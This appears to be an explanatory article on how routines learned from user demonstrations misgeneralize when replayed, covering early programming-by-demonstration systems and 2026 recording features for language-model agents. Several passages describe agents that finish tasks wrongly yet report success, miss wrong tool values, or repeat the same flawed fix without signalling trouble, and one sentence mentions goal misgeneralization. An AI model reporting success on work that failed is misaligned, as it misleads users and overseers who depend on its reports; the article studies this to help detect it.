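# How demonstrated routines misgeneralize when an agent replays them in changed conditions

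## What a demonstrated routine is and how replay can go wrong

In programming by demonstration, a user teaches a computer a task by performing it instead of writing a program. Software records the user's actions and the screens they appeared on, and each recorded performance is a *demonstration*. From one or a few demonstrations, the system infers a reusable procedure, called a *routine*. Running the routine later is called *replay*. Replay may repeat the recorded actions exactly, or an agent (a program, nowadays usually built on a language model, that chooses its own actions toward a goal) may use them as guidance. In both cases, the routine depends on a guess about which features of the demonstration mattered to the user, and a wrong guess may do no harm until conditions change.

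For example, a user orders coffee for the office by searching an online shop, clicking an item, adding it to the basket and paying. The item costs $14 and is the first one listed, the cheapest, and the brand the office always drinks. When an agent replays the routine a month later, the usual brand costs $31, an unknown brand is cheapest at $12, and a sponsored item is at the top of the list.

| Rule that fits the demonstration | Purchase on the day | Purchase a month later |
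|---|---|---|
| Take the first item listed | usual brand, $14 | sponsored item |
| Take the cheapest item | usual brand, $14 | unknown brand, $12 |
| Take the usual brand | usual brand, $14 | usual brand, $31 |

The demonstration fits all three rules equally well, but a month later they lead to three different purchases. The user may have meant none of them. The recording also fits a fourth rule, "Buy the usual brand, but ask me if the price has become unreasonable."

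OpenAI launched its recording feature, Record & Replay, on June 18, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On July 21, *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported that Anthropic was rolling out a similar feature to paying subscribers. How a copied routine behaves in changed conditions therefore now matters to ordinary users as well as researchers.

### From recording to replay

A routine passes through four stages: recording, inference, storage and replay. Each one loses or adds something.

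Recording a person at work produces a trace, which is an ordered list of clicks, keystrokes and screen images. The trace doesn't include the person's reasons. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces with the help of demonstrations, describes one way to fill them in when preparing human recordings as training data. The recordings supply the type of each action and its arguments, but not the reasoning that the model is also supposed to learn, so a second model adds the reasoning afterwards without changing the human's actions. The added reasoning may be sensible, but it is a reconstruction. For the coffee trace, a model could write "picks the cheapest" or "picks the usual brand" beside the same click, and either note would match the screen.

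According to *UI-Mate*, a screenshot from just before a click may show the cursor already hovering over the target, or a page that has not finished loading. The project replaces such frames with earlier or later ones. In the coffee order, a half-loaded results page might lack the sponsored slot.

Inference turns the trace into a procedure general enough to run again. The system has to decide which values are *parameters*, meant to change from run to run, and which are *constants*. The number of bags is probably a parameter, and the delivery address is probably a constant, at least until the office moves. The system must also choose a *locator*, a rule for finding a page element again, such as its position, its label or a path through the page's code. Any locator that finds the search box will do, but the locator for the coffee determines which product is ordered. "The first result" and "the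 link whose text contains the brand name" can select different products, so choosing between them means choosing among the rules in the table.

Storage turns the inferred procedure into a saved object, which may be a script or a *skill*, meaning written instructions, sometimes with code, that a language-model agent reads before acting. The agent can't later use anything the saved form omits. If the routine keeps the brand name but drops the price, an agent that meets the $31 bag has no record of the $14 to compare it with. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a system for replaying computer workflows that a user has shown once. It attributes the system's robustness less to any single component for reading the screen than to preserving the context that replay will need and combining execution with explicit validation and recovery.

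Replay takes the saved routine, the parameter values for this run, and the shop's current page as inputs. It results in an order and a charge on a card, and usually also a message that the task is complete.

### Intent, preconditions and postconditions

The *intent* is what the user wanted the demonstrated actions to achieve, including conditions the user never stated. "Coffee that people here will drink, at a price nobody will question" comes closer to the intent of the order than any list of clicks. Much of the intent went unstated because its conditions already held on the day of the demonstration. The price was normal, the office was open and the cupboard was empty, so the user had no reason to mention them.

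Some of it can be stated explicitly in the routine. A *precondition* must be true before a step or a whole routine runs, for example that the usual brand is in stock or that someone will be in the office to take the delivery. A *postcondition* should be true afterwards, for example that the confirmation page shows one order of the usual brand for about $14.

Good postconditions are hard to write because they can be too loose or too strict. "A confirmation page appears" holds for all three purchases in the table, so it catches no errors. "The total is exactly $14" rejects a $14.50 order that the user would have been happy with. *UI-Mate* tests for both faults in its automatic graders, which score an agent during training rather than check a user's saved routine. One probe turns a successful end state into a plausible but incorrect one, which the grader should reject. Another builds a different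 but legitimate end state, which the grader should accept.

### Visible and silent failure

Suppose the shop renames its "Add to basket" button and the routine, which looks for the old label, stops with an error. That is a *visible failure*: the replay halts or reports that something is wrong. The office has no coffee, but the user knows it and can order by hand. Suppose instead that the routine clicks the first result, buys the sponsored item, reaches the confirmation page and reports success. If the user did not want the sponsored item, that is a *silent failure*: every step completes and the result is not what the user wanted. (When a learned system keeps its abilities in a new setting but competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization.)

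Whether a replay has failed silently depends on the user's intent, so a log of clicks cannot settle it. The $31 purchase is a failure for a user who cares about the budget and a success for one whose colleagues will drink only that coffee, yet the logs would be identical. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of agent tools, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool. It stresses that a successful tool call does not establish that the agent has completed the task correctly. In the coffee order, the search, click and payment all work, but the purchase may not be what the user wanted.

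*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice a wrong value from a tool call when no error message comes with it. Six language models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and travel booking, and the experiment injected a single fault into each run. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others the call succeeded but returned a value with the right form and the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent or a list missing one element. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The 58.8% figure somewhat overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong.

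The three explicit errors in the experiment called for different responses (try again, do without the tool, rewrite the call), yet agents detected them at rates within a percentage point of one another. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal and not to the content of what the tool returns. Adding an instruction to check every result did not help a pair of models from one family, which detected 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. Models with an extra reasoning phase recovered at the same rate as similar models without one. They changed their next action more often, but the share of faults they treated as problems was 9.3 points lower.

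These figures apply to replay only by analogy. The faults were broken tools, not outdated routines, and the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, two from DeepSeek and two Qwen3 variants, are much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026. The coding also relied on what each agent wrote, so an agent that noticed an anomaly but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. Still, the coffee order looks harder than the experiment in one respect. An agent could sometimes detect Kraishan's false values from within the task, as when a fuel reading exceeded the size of the tank. The $31 price is correct and nothing on the page contradicts it, so an agent would have reason to doubt it only after comparing it with last month's price or with what the user had in mind.

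In the experiment, wrong values hardly changed the final state of the environment. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a separate fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. Kraishan warns against treating this as reassuring, because a value that an agent only reads changes its report and not its actions. A wrong value could do more harm in a shopping routine, which spends money based on what it finds on the page.

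### Why silent failure is worse when nobody is watching

A user watching the screen can catch a mistake during replay, for example by seeing $31 in the basket and closing the window. Unattended runs, which Anthropic and OpenAI both now offer, lose that check. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes tasks that run automatically on a recurring basis. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, could hand over a job on some signed-in websites and step away. OpenAI's agent still asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as a payment, so the coffee order would pause at the checkout. The user would then have one chance to notice the price, but only if they read the request and remember what the coffee used to cost. A routine that compiles a weekly report may never reach a payment or similar action, so a wrong column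 in the report can go through without a pause.

A visible failure also limits the loss, because the routine stops and somebody repairs it after one missed order. After a silent failure, the schedule continues. If the user would not have paid $31, the monthly order wastes $17 each time compared with the old price, or $204 a year. All twelve runs report success, so an error count won't reveal the waste. Kraishan observes that agents miss the same failures that error-rate dashboards miss, and recommends checking values at the point where they reach the agent.

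Comparing repeated runs may not reveal an error, because evidence from programming suggests that agents can make the same mistake each time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that repeatedly submitted incorrect fixes without any sign of trouble. The five wrong fixes that an agent produced for the same task were nearly identical. The agent had misread the problem in the same way on every run, and an observer might mistake that consistency for reliability. A stored routine gives even more reason to expect repeated errors, because the misreading is saved in the file. Having a second model check the work helps, but less than one would hope. The tasks on which GPT-5 and Llama 4 failed silently overlapped heavily, although for each of 16 tasks, only one of the study's four models failed this way.

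### What can change between demonstration and replay

Changes *in the interface* alter where things are or how the page presents them. In the coffee order, the shop inserts a sponsored slot above the search results and pushes everything else down by one. *AppAgent-Claw* assumes that replay happens on the same machine with sufficiently similar monitor and window layouts, and it explicitly claims no evidence of robustness to arbitrary redesign. Interface changes often produce visible failures, because a locator that finds nothing leaves the routine with nothing to click. The sponsored slot causes a failure that is harder to notice, because the locator "first result" still finds a match, which is now the sponsored item.

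*The values on the page* can change while the layout stays the same. For example, the price of the usual brand may rise from $14 to $31 while its name, picture and button stay the same. Every locator still works, so better locators wouldn't help, and a routine that finds the brand by name will buy it at any price. Whether it should depends on what the user intended, and the demonstration included only one price.

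Changes *in the user's circumstances* may not show on the shop's website. For example, the office may have closed, or a colleague may have ordered coffee yesterday. The brand could still be first in the list, cheapest and $14, as in the demonstration, but ordering it would be a mistake. An agent that compares today's page with the recorded one will find that they match. To discover the problem, it would have to ask the user or look somewhere the user never looked during the demonstration, such as the office calendar or the order history.

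## How programming-by-demonstration systems generalized from examples

The simplest way to reuse a demonstration is to replay the user's input exactly, as a macro recorder does with stored keystrokes and mouse clicks. Wolber and Myers, in a chapter of Henry Lieberman's 2001 collection *Your Wish Is My Command*, describe programming by demonstration as an elaboration of the macro recorder. Systems that went beyond macro recording differed in how much they inferred from the recorded input and how much of that inference the user could see.

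For his dissertation, *Programming by Example* (1984), Halbert added recording to a simulation of the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons and a mouse. He listed the five steps a literal recorder would store when a user files a document in a folder: move the cursor to point (430,540), press the left button, press the Move key, move the cursor to point (300,300), and press the left button again. If the user later moves the folder, the last click will miss it when the recording is replayed.

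Storing the command and the object's name instead of the coordinates avoids that problem, but the recorder still can't handle values that vary. In *Eager*, a chapter of his 1993 collection *Watch What I Do*, Cypher describes a user who selects "William" in "Dear William" and then "Mrs. Julie Kincaid" in "Dear Mrs. Julie Kincaid". A macro can't select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter because it can't form the rule "all of the words following 'Dear'".

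### Halbert's data descriptions

Whether a recording contains the rule the user followed depends partly on the interface. A user who types "delete *.BAS" to remove every program written in BASIC has put the rule into the command, so a recorder that stores the keystrokes also stores the rule. A user with a mouse looks through a list containing A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS, then selects and deletes the two BASIC files. As Halbert points out, this user did the search mentally and never communicated it to the system. The recording fits the patterns "*.BAS", "A*.BAS" and "A*.*" equally well, but they select different files if the folder also contains B.BAS or AGENDA.TXT.

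Halbert lists several reasons why a user might choose an object. The user may want that same object every time, or whatever object an earlier step produced. The object may stand in for a parameter. The user may also have picked it for some characteristic, which causes the most trouble. A click on a document can mean this document, the newest document or the third document in the list. Containers are ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who prints a document from a folder may want that document printed again, or may want whatever the folder contains when the routine is replayed.

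A system could try to infer from several examples how to find the right object on each run. Halbert decided against this because the system's guess could always be wrong. Instead, his prototype, SmallStar, gave every object in a recorded program a *data description* that specified how to find it on the next run. The initial description followed a fixed rule, whatever the example. For instance, SmallStar always treated an icon as if the user had chosen it by name.

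The user could then correct the description on a form, which Halbert, in *SmallStar*, also a chapter of the 1993 collection, describes in detail. For a document, the form offered four choices:

- a name or a pattern such as "Chapter*", which the user could narrow by date
- the first or last position in a folder
- a prompt asking the user to choose during the run
- any document at all

An earlier version had asked for this information during recording, but users found the questions distracting.

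SmallStar also had to decide whether two uses of an object were connected. If a user printed two documents on the same printer, the system assumed the printer should be the same in both steps on every later run. Halbert reports that this assumption rarely failed, and a user who wanted two different printers could separate the steps by hand.

The form had no option for "the third document", and one user in Halbert's trials got stuck because she wanted the two newest documents in a folder. If several objects matched a description, SmallStar picked one arbitrarily, so a program could silently process the wrong document.

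Five Xerox employees each spent between one and two hours with the system. All five already used the Star in their daily work and had at least some exposure to programming. They usually managed to program a task, sometimes with a little coaching, and all said they would use the feature if the real Star had it. Halbert ran the sessions himself, took notes, and called them trials, not experiments. The trials are fair evidence that people can learn to edit a data description, but weaker evidence about whether people would notice a wrong one unprompted, since Halbert had walked each user through a correction.

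### Eager's visible predictions

Eager, which Cypher (1991) introduced in *EAGER*, inferred rules from repetition without the user telling it to record. It ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards. After each user action, Eager searched the history for an earlier use of the same command on an object that formed a regular pattern with the current one, such as Tuesday and Wednesday or button 6 and button 7. When it found a match, it treated the later action as the start of a second pass through a loop. It then compared each new action with the corresponding action in the first pass. If every pair fit a pattern, Eager displayed an icon.

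In Cypher's main example, a user copies the subject line of each message into a numbered list. The subject is words 2 to 3 of the line in the first message and words 2 to 5 in the second. Eager could not predict from those positions alone where the next subject would end. But HyperCard also reported that the lines were three and five words long, so Eager could form the rule "from the second word to the last".

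Before taking over, Eager highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would select next. Selecting that item confirmed the rule, and if the user selected something else, Eager revised it. This checking took no extra work because the user was already doing the task. When the user clicked the icon, Eager completed the rest of the task.

Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks each and told them nothing about Eager. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly in HyperCard, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even though people used different strategies and sometimes varied their steps from one pass to the next. Three people clicked Eager's icon as soon as it appeared, without comparing the green highlights with their own next steps. Three others did several more steps by hand before clicking, and one never clicked. All seven were uncomfortable about giving up control. In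 response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of any stack it was about to change and added a mode that paused for confirmation before each action.

Highlighting the next item doesn't show where a loop will end. Cypher imagines a user who expects the system to delete the documents in one folder but watches it delete every document on the disk. Eager reduced this risk by stopping at the end of the first structure it was working through, such as a stack of cards. It also didn't handle conditional steps or repetitions spread over time, such as inserting the date at the start of every new letter. Eager's rules therefore ran on the rest of the same material soon after the user's actions, so prices and page layouts had little time to change.

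### SMARTedit's version spaces

SMARTedit, described in *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003), was a text editor that learned repetitive edits from demonstrations. It kept a set of rules that fit the demonstrations and used all of them to predict the next step. Each candidate rule is called a *hypothesis*, and a *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in the system's language that agree with every example so far.

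An example is a pair (*i*, *o*), where *i* is the state of the editor before an action and *o* is the state afterwards. The state consists of the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and the selection. A hypothesis *h* is a function from one state to another, and it agrees with the example if *h*(*i*) = *o*. If *H* is the set of all hypotheses that the system can express and *D* is the list of examples, the version space is

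VS(*H*, *D*) = { *h* in *H* : *h*(*i*) = *o* for every (*i*, *o*) in *D* }

Each new example removes the hypotheses that would have produced a different result. Suppose the cursor moves from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6. The version space keeps "move to the next line" and "move to the beginning of line 6", while "move to line 7" is removed. Because SMARTedit compared states and ignored keystrokes, a user could overshoot the target and come back, or correct a typing error, without affecting the result.

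SMARTedit built the space of whole programs out of smaller spaces, using two main operations. A *union* pools alternatives, such as moving the cursor to a row and column, moving it by a number of characters, or moving it to a piece of text found by searching. A *join* combines spaces of actions in sequence, such as cursor movements followed by deletions. If any surviving first action can go with any surviving second action, the software can store the two sets separately. With 100 candidates for the move and 50 for the deletion, it stores 150 items to represent 5,000 programs.

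A single cursor movement can fit a very large number of text searches. If the cursor stops just before some text, the user may have been searching for its first character, its first two characters, or any longer stretch. To keep this set manageable, SMARTedit stored only the longest and shortest candidates. A second example shortened the longest candidate to the part that the two texts shared. SMARTedit also ruled out a short candidate if the cursor had passed an earlier match for it without stopping.

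Lau and colleagues demonstrate the method on a web page from which a user wants to delete all the comments. In HTML, the code of web pages, a comment begins with `<!--` and ends with `-->`. The user moves the cursor to the start of the first comment, which happens to follow the word "sample", and deletes the comment. That one demonstration leaves many candidates for the first step, including these:

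| Candidate for the first step | Where it leads on the second pass | After the second example |
|---|---|---|
| Move to row 4, column 21 | the position of the first comment | removed |
| Move to after "sample" | the next "sample", if there is one | removed |
| Move to after "ample" | the end of the word "example" | removed |
| Move to before `<!--` | the start of the second comment | kept |

To predict the next step, SMARTedit ran the remaining hypotheses on the current text. Each one had a weight, and hypotheses that led to the same result pooled their weights, much like votes:

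P(*o*) = the sum of P(*f*) over all hypotheses *f* for which *f*(*i*) = *o*

The designers had set the initial weights by hand, and among text searches these weights favored strings of exactly five characters. Because "ample" has five characters and `<!--` has four, SMARTedit first predicted the end of the word "example", with a probability of 36%. The correct position came second, with 26%. The user pressed "Try another guess" and accepted the correct position, which supplied the second example. By the third comment, the correct prediction had a probability of 93%.

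Some ambiguity can remain after a second example. The first demonstration also fits the rule "move to before the next `<`", which works if no other HTML tag comes before the next comment. If a paragraph tag came first, this rule would put the cursor in front of the paragraph. The second step, deleting everything up to the end of the comment, would then remove the paragraph too, and neither step would report an error.

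Learning theory gives an idea of how many examples a guarantee would take. Lau and colleagues cite the bound

*m* > (1/ε) (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

where *m* is the number of examples, |*H*| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 hypotheses, an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of doing worse, the bound comes to about 100 examples. The users in their study didn't want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice. SMARTedit therefore relied heavily on its restricted language and hand-chosen weights. The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, an assumption that a redesigned page or a new price can break. Even without such a change, a small sample can mislead. Lau and colleagues mention a list of papers that are all by one author, from which a system might learn that every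 author has that name.

Researchers assembled 30 text-editing tasks to test SMARTedit. One of them demonstrated each task, and the team counted how many demonstrations the system needed before it got all the remaining repetitions right. Nine tasks took one demonstration, nine took two and four took three. The other eight took between 4 and 19.

The task that needed 19 examples involved reformatting an array of numbers over 117 repetitions. After two demonstrations, SMARTedit performed the next 16 repetitions correctly. The nineteenth crossed a row boundary in the data. Two rules that had given the same results until then gave different ones, and SMARTedit had assigned the wrong rule the higher probability. A user who had seen 16 correct results in a row could easily have stopped checking. Three examples would have been enough if the row boundary had come up earlier, so the choice of examples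 mattered more here than their number.

A separate study had six computer science students do seven tasks, first with SMARTedit and then by hand, an order that favored the manual work. All six finished the first six tasks with SMARTedit, except that two failed the fifth. The seventh task required a loop inside another loop. Only one student completed it that way, though another worked around this by going through the data twice. New users began to save time on tasks with about 15 repetitions. Two of SMARTedit's developers timed themselves on a single task and broke even after five repetitions.

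### Labels, parameters and spoken clarification

CoScripter, originally called Koala, recorded routines in the web browser and saved them for later use. Leshed, Haber and colleagues developed it at IBM after interviews showed that office workers needed ways to automate online procedures and share knowledge about them (*CoScripter*). Mozilla (2007) compared it to bookmarking a series of actions, such as the steps in a search for houses in Palo Alto. Unlike a loop that finishes the current file, such a script might run weeks later on a page with different contents.

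CoScripter recorded each action as a line of readable, editable text. Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, reproduced a script for updating a Facebook status. One line enters 'your "e-mail address"' into the "Email:" textbox, and another clicks the "Login" button. The quoted labels serve as locators, so the script still works if the button moves. The word "your" marks the address as a parameter, and the script gives Tessa Lau's address as an example. Udell also noticed that the script had originally clicked "Password" instead of "Login", an error anyone could have spotted by reading the line without running the script.

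Some people adopted CoScripter. In *End-user programming in the wild*, Bogart, Burnett and colleagues (2008) collected from the internet more than 1,400 scripts written by early adopters. That number is evidence of interest, but it doesn't measure how often the scripts worked as intended.

A label identifies a field, but it doesn't show whether the value the user typed there should stay the same. Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) studied how an agent could resolve this by talking with the user. In their experiment, users taught word-processing tasks to an agent called Turvy, played by a researcher behind a screen. One task was to add a heading such as "[Agre 88]" to each of 18 entries in a bibliography. When a user typed "88", Turvy took it for a constant and proposed typing "88" for the next entry. The user replied that it should be the last two digits at the end of the entry and pointed to them.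 Turvy then stated the rule in its own words for the user to confirm.

Four of the 18 entries served as examples, and Turvy did nearly all the editing on the other 14, making an average of four mistakes for the user to correct. A human was playing the agent, so these results show what a dialogue could achieve, not what software could do at the time. Based on the study, Lieberman and Maulsby advise that the agent offer a guess, to which the user can respond with a hint, instead of asking "Why did you do this?" When Turvy asked one user why she had selected both words of the surname "van Lehn", she answered that they made up his last name, but Turvy had no knowledge of names. She could, however, confirm Turvy's suggestion that it should look for a lowercase word.

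SUGILITE, which Toby Li, Amos Azaria and Brad Myers presented in 2017, combined speech and demonstration on Android phones. A user could say "order a cappuccino" and then show how to do it in a coffee shop's app. The software compared the words of the command with the labels of the items the user tapped. If "cappuccino" appeared in both, it treated the drink as a parameter and took other values from the same menu. If a tapped item fit several descriptions, it could ask the user which one to use. A spoken command can supply part of the intent that a recording leaves out, but only the part the user thinks to mention. "Order our usual coffee" would rule out the sponsored item in the office example, but would not indicate whether $31 is acceptable.

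### Why the systems failed with users

By 2008, researchers had published many papers on programming-by-demonstration (PBD) systems, but none of the technologies had been widely adopted, according to *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008). Tessa Lau had worked on SMARTedit, CoScripter and Sheepdog, the last of which learned to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts. Her report identifies usability as a critical barrier to adoption. It draws on user studies and informal feedback but gives no counts, so readers can't tell from it how common each problem was. An article with nearly the same title followed in AAAI's *AI Magazine*, Vol. 30 No. 4 (2010).

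SMARTedit and CoScripter handled errors badly in opposite ways. If a user made a mistake in a demonstration, or wanted something that SMARTedit's language couldn't express, SMARTedit eliminated every hypothesis and stopped making predictions. The user had to start again, probably without understanding why. CoScripter could misinterpret one line mid-script, perform the wrong actions from then on, and still report that it had finished successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice. She recommends detecting failure and failing gracefully, but doesn't explain how CoScripter could have detected that it had gone wrong.

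Fixing a wrong procedure in Sheepdog required recording another demonstration and retraining the system. SMARTedit's users wanted to change a step such as "set the font size to 12" directly. Lau therefore calls for learning algorithms whose results people can edit without retraining. She also recommends partial automation, in which users can add their own steps and the system can cope with interruptions. An early version of Sheepdog assumed that everything on the screen belonged to the task, so it could fail when an instant message popped up.

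Automation also had to be worth the effort. SMARTedit was a separate editor, and people didn't want to switch programs for a quick change they could make by hand. Some CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task. These complaints fit the break-even figures from the SMARTedit study, in which newcomers saved no time by automating short tasks.

Lau links trust to whether users can see what a system has learned. Sheepdog stored its procedures in a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of states and transitions, and users could find out what a procedure would do only by running it. Its intended users, system administrators, worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau notes that 99% accuracy is little comfort if the remaining 1% can be destructive. In Lieberman's 2001 collection, McDaniel likewise warns that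 machine learning can seem unreliable and mysterious to people without training.

CoScripter showed every step in language close to what people already used for browsing. SMARTedit also displayed its best hypothesis, but users complained that instructions such as "set the CharWeight to 1", which meant "make the text bold", were hard to understand. They would have preferred a summary such as "delete all hyperlinks" to a list of small editing commands.

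Eager avoided this problem by highlighting the next item instead of describing the rule. A highlight is easier to understand, but it can't distinguish between rules that select the same next item. A green highlight on the $14 bag would have fit all three rules for choosing the coffee. A written step such as "click the first result" would have given the user a chance to spot the mistake before the sponsored item appeared. But a user can only check the conditions that the text states, and "buy the usual brand" doesn't mention price.

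## How language-model agents turn a recording into a reusable skill

CoScripter turned each recorded action into a line of text, and a person had to supply anything the clicks didn't express. The recording features that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026 use a language model to write the text. The resulting skill can include reasons, exceptions and checks as well as steps. The model has to take these from the recording, the user's explanations or its guess about what the user wanted.

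OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes the process in Codex, the company's agent app. The user can start by stating the goal and naming the inputs that will vary. The user then performs the task on a Mac while Codex observes the actions and window contents. Afterwards, Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, the inputs, the steps and how to check the outcome. To replay it, the user starts a new conversation, asks for the skill and gives the new values. Codex may then use clicks, browser actions or plugins, so it can reach the result by a different route from the user's. OpenAI recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and clear success criteria.

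*How to create custom skills* describes Anthropic's version, in which the user sends Claude a video of the screen along with clicks, typing and, if the microphone is on, speech. A recording can run for about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a skill for the user to save or dismiss.

Research systems from 2025 and 2026 turn a recording into a finished skill in stages, and a wrong generalization can enter at any of them.

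### Recording and annotation

A recorder captures what the user does but misses most of what the user considers. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension, tested with 12 people, that logs actions such as clicks, typed text, form submissions and page changes. It does not log a comparison of prices that the user makes by eye. Recordings can also contain too much. OpenAI advises users to stop recording when the workflow is complete and leave out unrelated cleanup, which Codex could mistake for part of the task.

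Narration can supply some of the missing reasons. Anthropic suggests that users explain their work aloud as they record, including why they skip a step or how they choose between two options. In the coffee order, saying "I'm taking this one because it's the brand we always drink" would remove most of the ambiguity. Anthropic keeps screenshots from the session but not the video or audio, so a spoken reason can guide later runs only if Claude writes it into the skill.

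Next, software has to turn thousands of input events into a readable account. In *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a recorder captures video at 30 frames per second and logs each mouse and keyboard event. A cleaning program then merges keystrokes into words, applies the user's backspaces and joins each press and release into one click. The cleaned log contains the final text but not what the user typed and then deleted.

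For each remaining action, ShowUI-Aloha puts a red X where the user clicked and gives a vision-language model a close-up, the full screen and a summary of up to three earlier steps. The model writes four fields: what is on the screen, what the user was probably thinking, what the user did and what should happen next. In one example, a user types "GITHUB" into the search bar, and the model writes that the user wants "to find and possibly open the GitHub Desktop application". This guess is reasonable, but the planner later receives such guesses as part of the demonstration whether or not they are right.

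*Work2Skill* (October 2026) describes an agent that returns to the recording as it writes the skill, inspecting whatever evidence it needs and revising the text as it goes. The recorder aligns the user's inputs with screen images and, where available, with accessibility data (the labels that programs provide for screen readers). Checking the recording again can correct a misread button, but it won't help much if the reason for an action never appeared on the screen.

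### Subgoals, parameters and constants

A long list of actions doesn't show which ones belong together, so several systems divide it into subgoals. In *UI-Mate*, a model groups the steps into a few subtasks, each with a short goal and a completion criterion that an agent can check on the screen. The coffee order might become "find the coffee", "add it to the basket" and "pay". A criterion such as "one bag of coffee is in the basket" would be met even if the agent had added the sponsored item.

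An agent that divides a recording into subgoals must also decide how many times to repeat each one. If a user records the entry of three invoices, the recording doesn't show whether the agent should enter three next time or every invoice in the folder.

Systems must also separate parameters from constants, and they do this at different times. OpenAI asks users to name the inputs that may vary before they record. *AppAgent-Claw* identifies them after the recording. Its software proposes which typed text could change, and a person or another agent checks the proposals against the screenshots. Normally, only text that behaves like the content of a final message should become a parameter. Search terms should stay fixed, because a different search produces a different results page, where later clicks may miss their targets. Under this rule, the brand name in the coffee search would be a constant,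 which makes the replay more reliable but prevents the user from ordering tea with it.

Alloy waits until the user wants to reuse a workflow before deciding which values to generalize. One agent extracts the user's goals and constraints from the demonstration and keeps every concrete value unchanged. When the user later describes a new task, a second agent replaces the task-specific values with placeholders, and a third fills them in. In Li and colleagues' running example, a one-sentence request turns a workflow recorded for an iPhone into one for a Huawei phone. The request gives the system one difference between the tasks, which the recording alone could not provide. The system still has to infer the changes that the user doesn't mention, such as which manufacturer's website to visit.

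A skill can fail silently if the system fixes a value that should be a parameter, or makes a parameter of a value that should stay fixed. If it fixes the delivery address, the coffee goes to the old office after the user moves. If it treats the brand as a parameter and the user's request doesn't name one, the agent has to choose a brand itself.

### The written skill, the review and the choice of when to use it

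Writing the skill gives the user a chance to add what the demonstration left out. OpenAI advises users to refine the draft by stating "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. "Ask me before paying more than $20" would be a decision point in the coffee order, but the user has to think of adding it.

Anthropic shows the proposed skill on a card that the user must expand to read, so a user can click "Save" without reading the skill. If the new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Claude proposes updating that skill instead of creating a new one. A second demonstration can therefore correct the first, as in SMARTedit. But SMARTedit's version space kept only rules that fit every example, whereas a rewritten skill may no longer fit the earlier demonstration.

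An agent with many skills also has to choose among them. According to Anthropic, Claude uses a description of at most 200 characters to decide when to invoke a skill, and it opens the full instructions only if it needs them. For the coffee order, the description could be "Order the usual office coffee from the online shop. Use when coffee is running low." A broader description, such as "Order office supplies", might lead Claude to open the coffee routine when somebody asks for printer paper. If the description is too narrow, Claude might ignore the skill and work out its own way to buy coffee.

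A condition in the body of the skill, such as "don't order while the office is closed", can't affect Claude's initial choice of whether to use the skill, because Claude hasn't read the body yet. The condition can only stop the run later. Anthropic recommends trying several prompts that should trigger the skill. It would also be worth trying a few that shouldn't.

In OpenAI's replay instructions, the user asks for the skill by name or reference, which avoids most of this problem. The app that accompanies *UI-Mate* likewise has the user attach a saved workflow to a task. The user can still pick the wrong routine but knows which one is about to run.

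### What strict replay and guided replay store

Once a skill exists, an agent can follow its steps as closely as possible or treat them as advice. GPA (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026), Instruction Agent (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) and AppAgent-Claw follow the recorded steps strictly. Researchers at Salesforce built GPA to replay a process from one demonstration, and researchers at Microsoft built Instruction Agent. ShowUI-Aloha, Alloy, Work2Skill and DemoCUA, the demonstration mode of UI-Mate, use the demonstration as guidance.

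| System | What it stores for replay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPA | each target together with the elements around it, and values that can vary | fixed pixel positions as the main locator |
| Instruction Agent | one written instruction per action, with the expected effect | page code and accessibility data |
| *AppAgent-Claw* | small images of each target, its relative position, window details and a fixed order of actions | individual key presses that it has merged into text |
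| *UI-Mate* | goals, completion criteria and descriptions of actions | pixel coordinates |
| ShowUI-Aloha | a screen description, presumed reason, action and expected effect for each step | duplicate events and corrected typing |
| Alloy | a graph of subtasks, each with a written prompt for its own agent | actions on elements that carry little information |

Strict replay has an advantage when a step matters for a reason the agent can't see. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who shops in Firefox because that browser holds their passwords. An agent that knows only the goal might open another browser and be unable to place the order. An agent that copies the step succeeds, but it will also copy accidental steps.

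### How well strict replay worked

GPA locates a button partly by its surroundings. Salesforce's *From One Demo to Reliable Automation* explains that GPA represents the screen as a graph, with a node for each button, field, icon and label and links between neighbors. If the target has moved or several elements look alike, GPA uses stable elements nearby as landmarks to locate it. Before each action, GPA also estimates its confidence in the match and pauses if that confidence is below a threshold.

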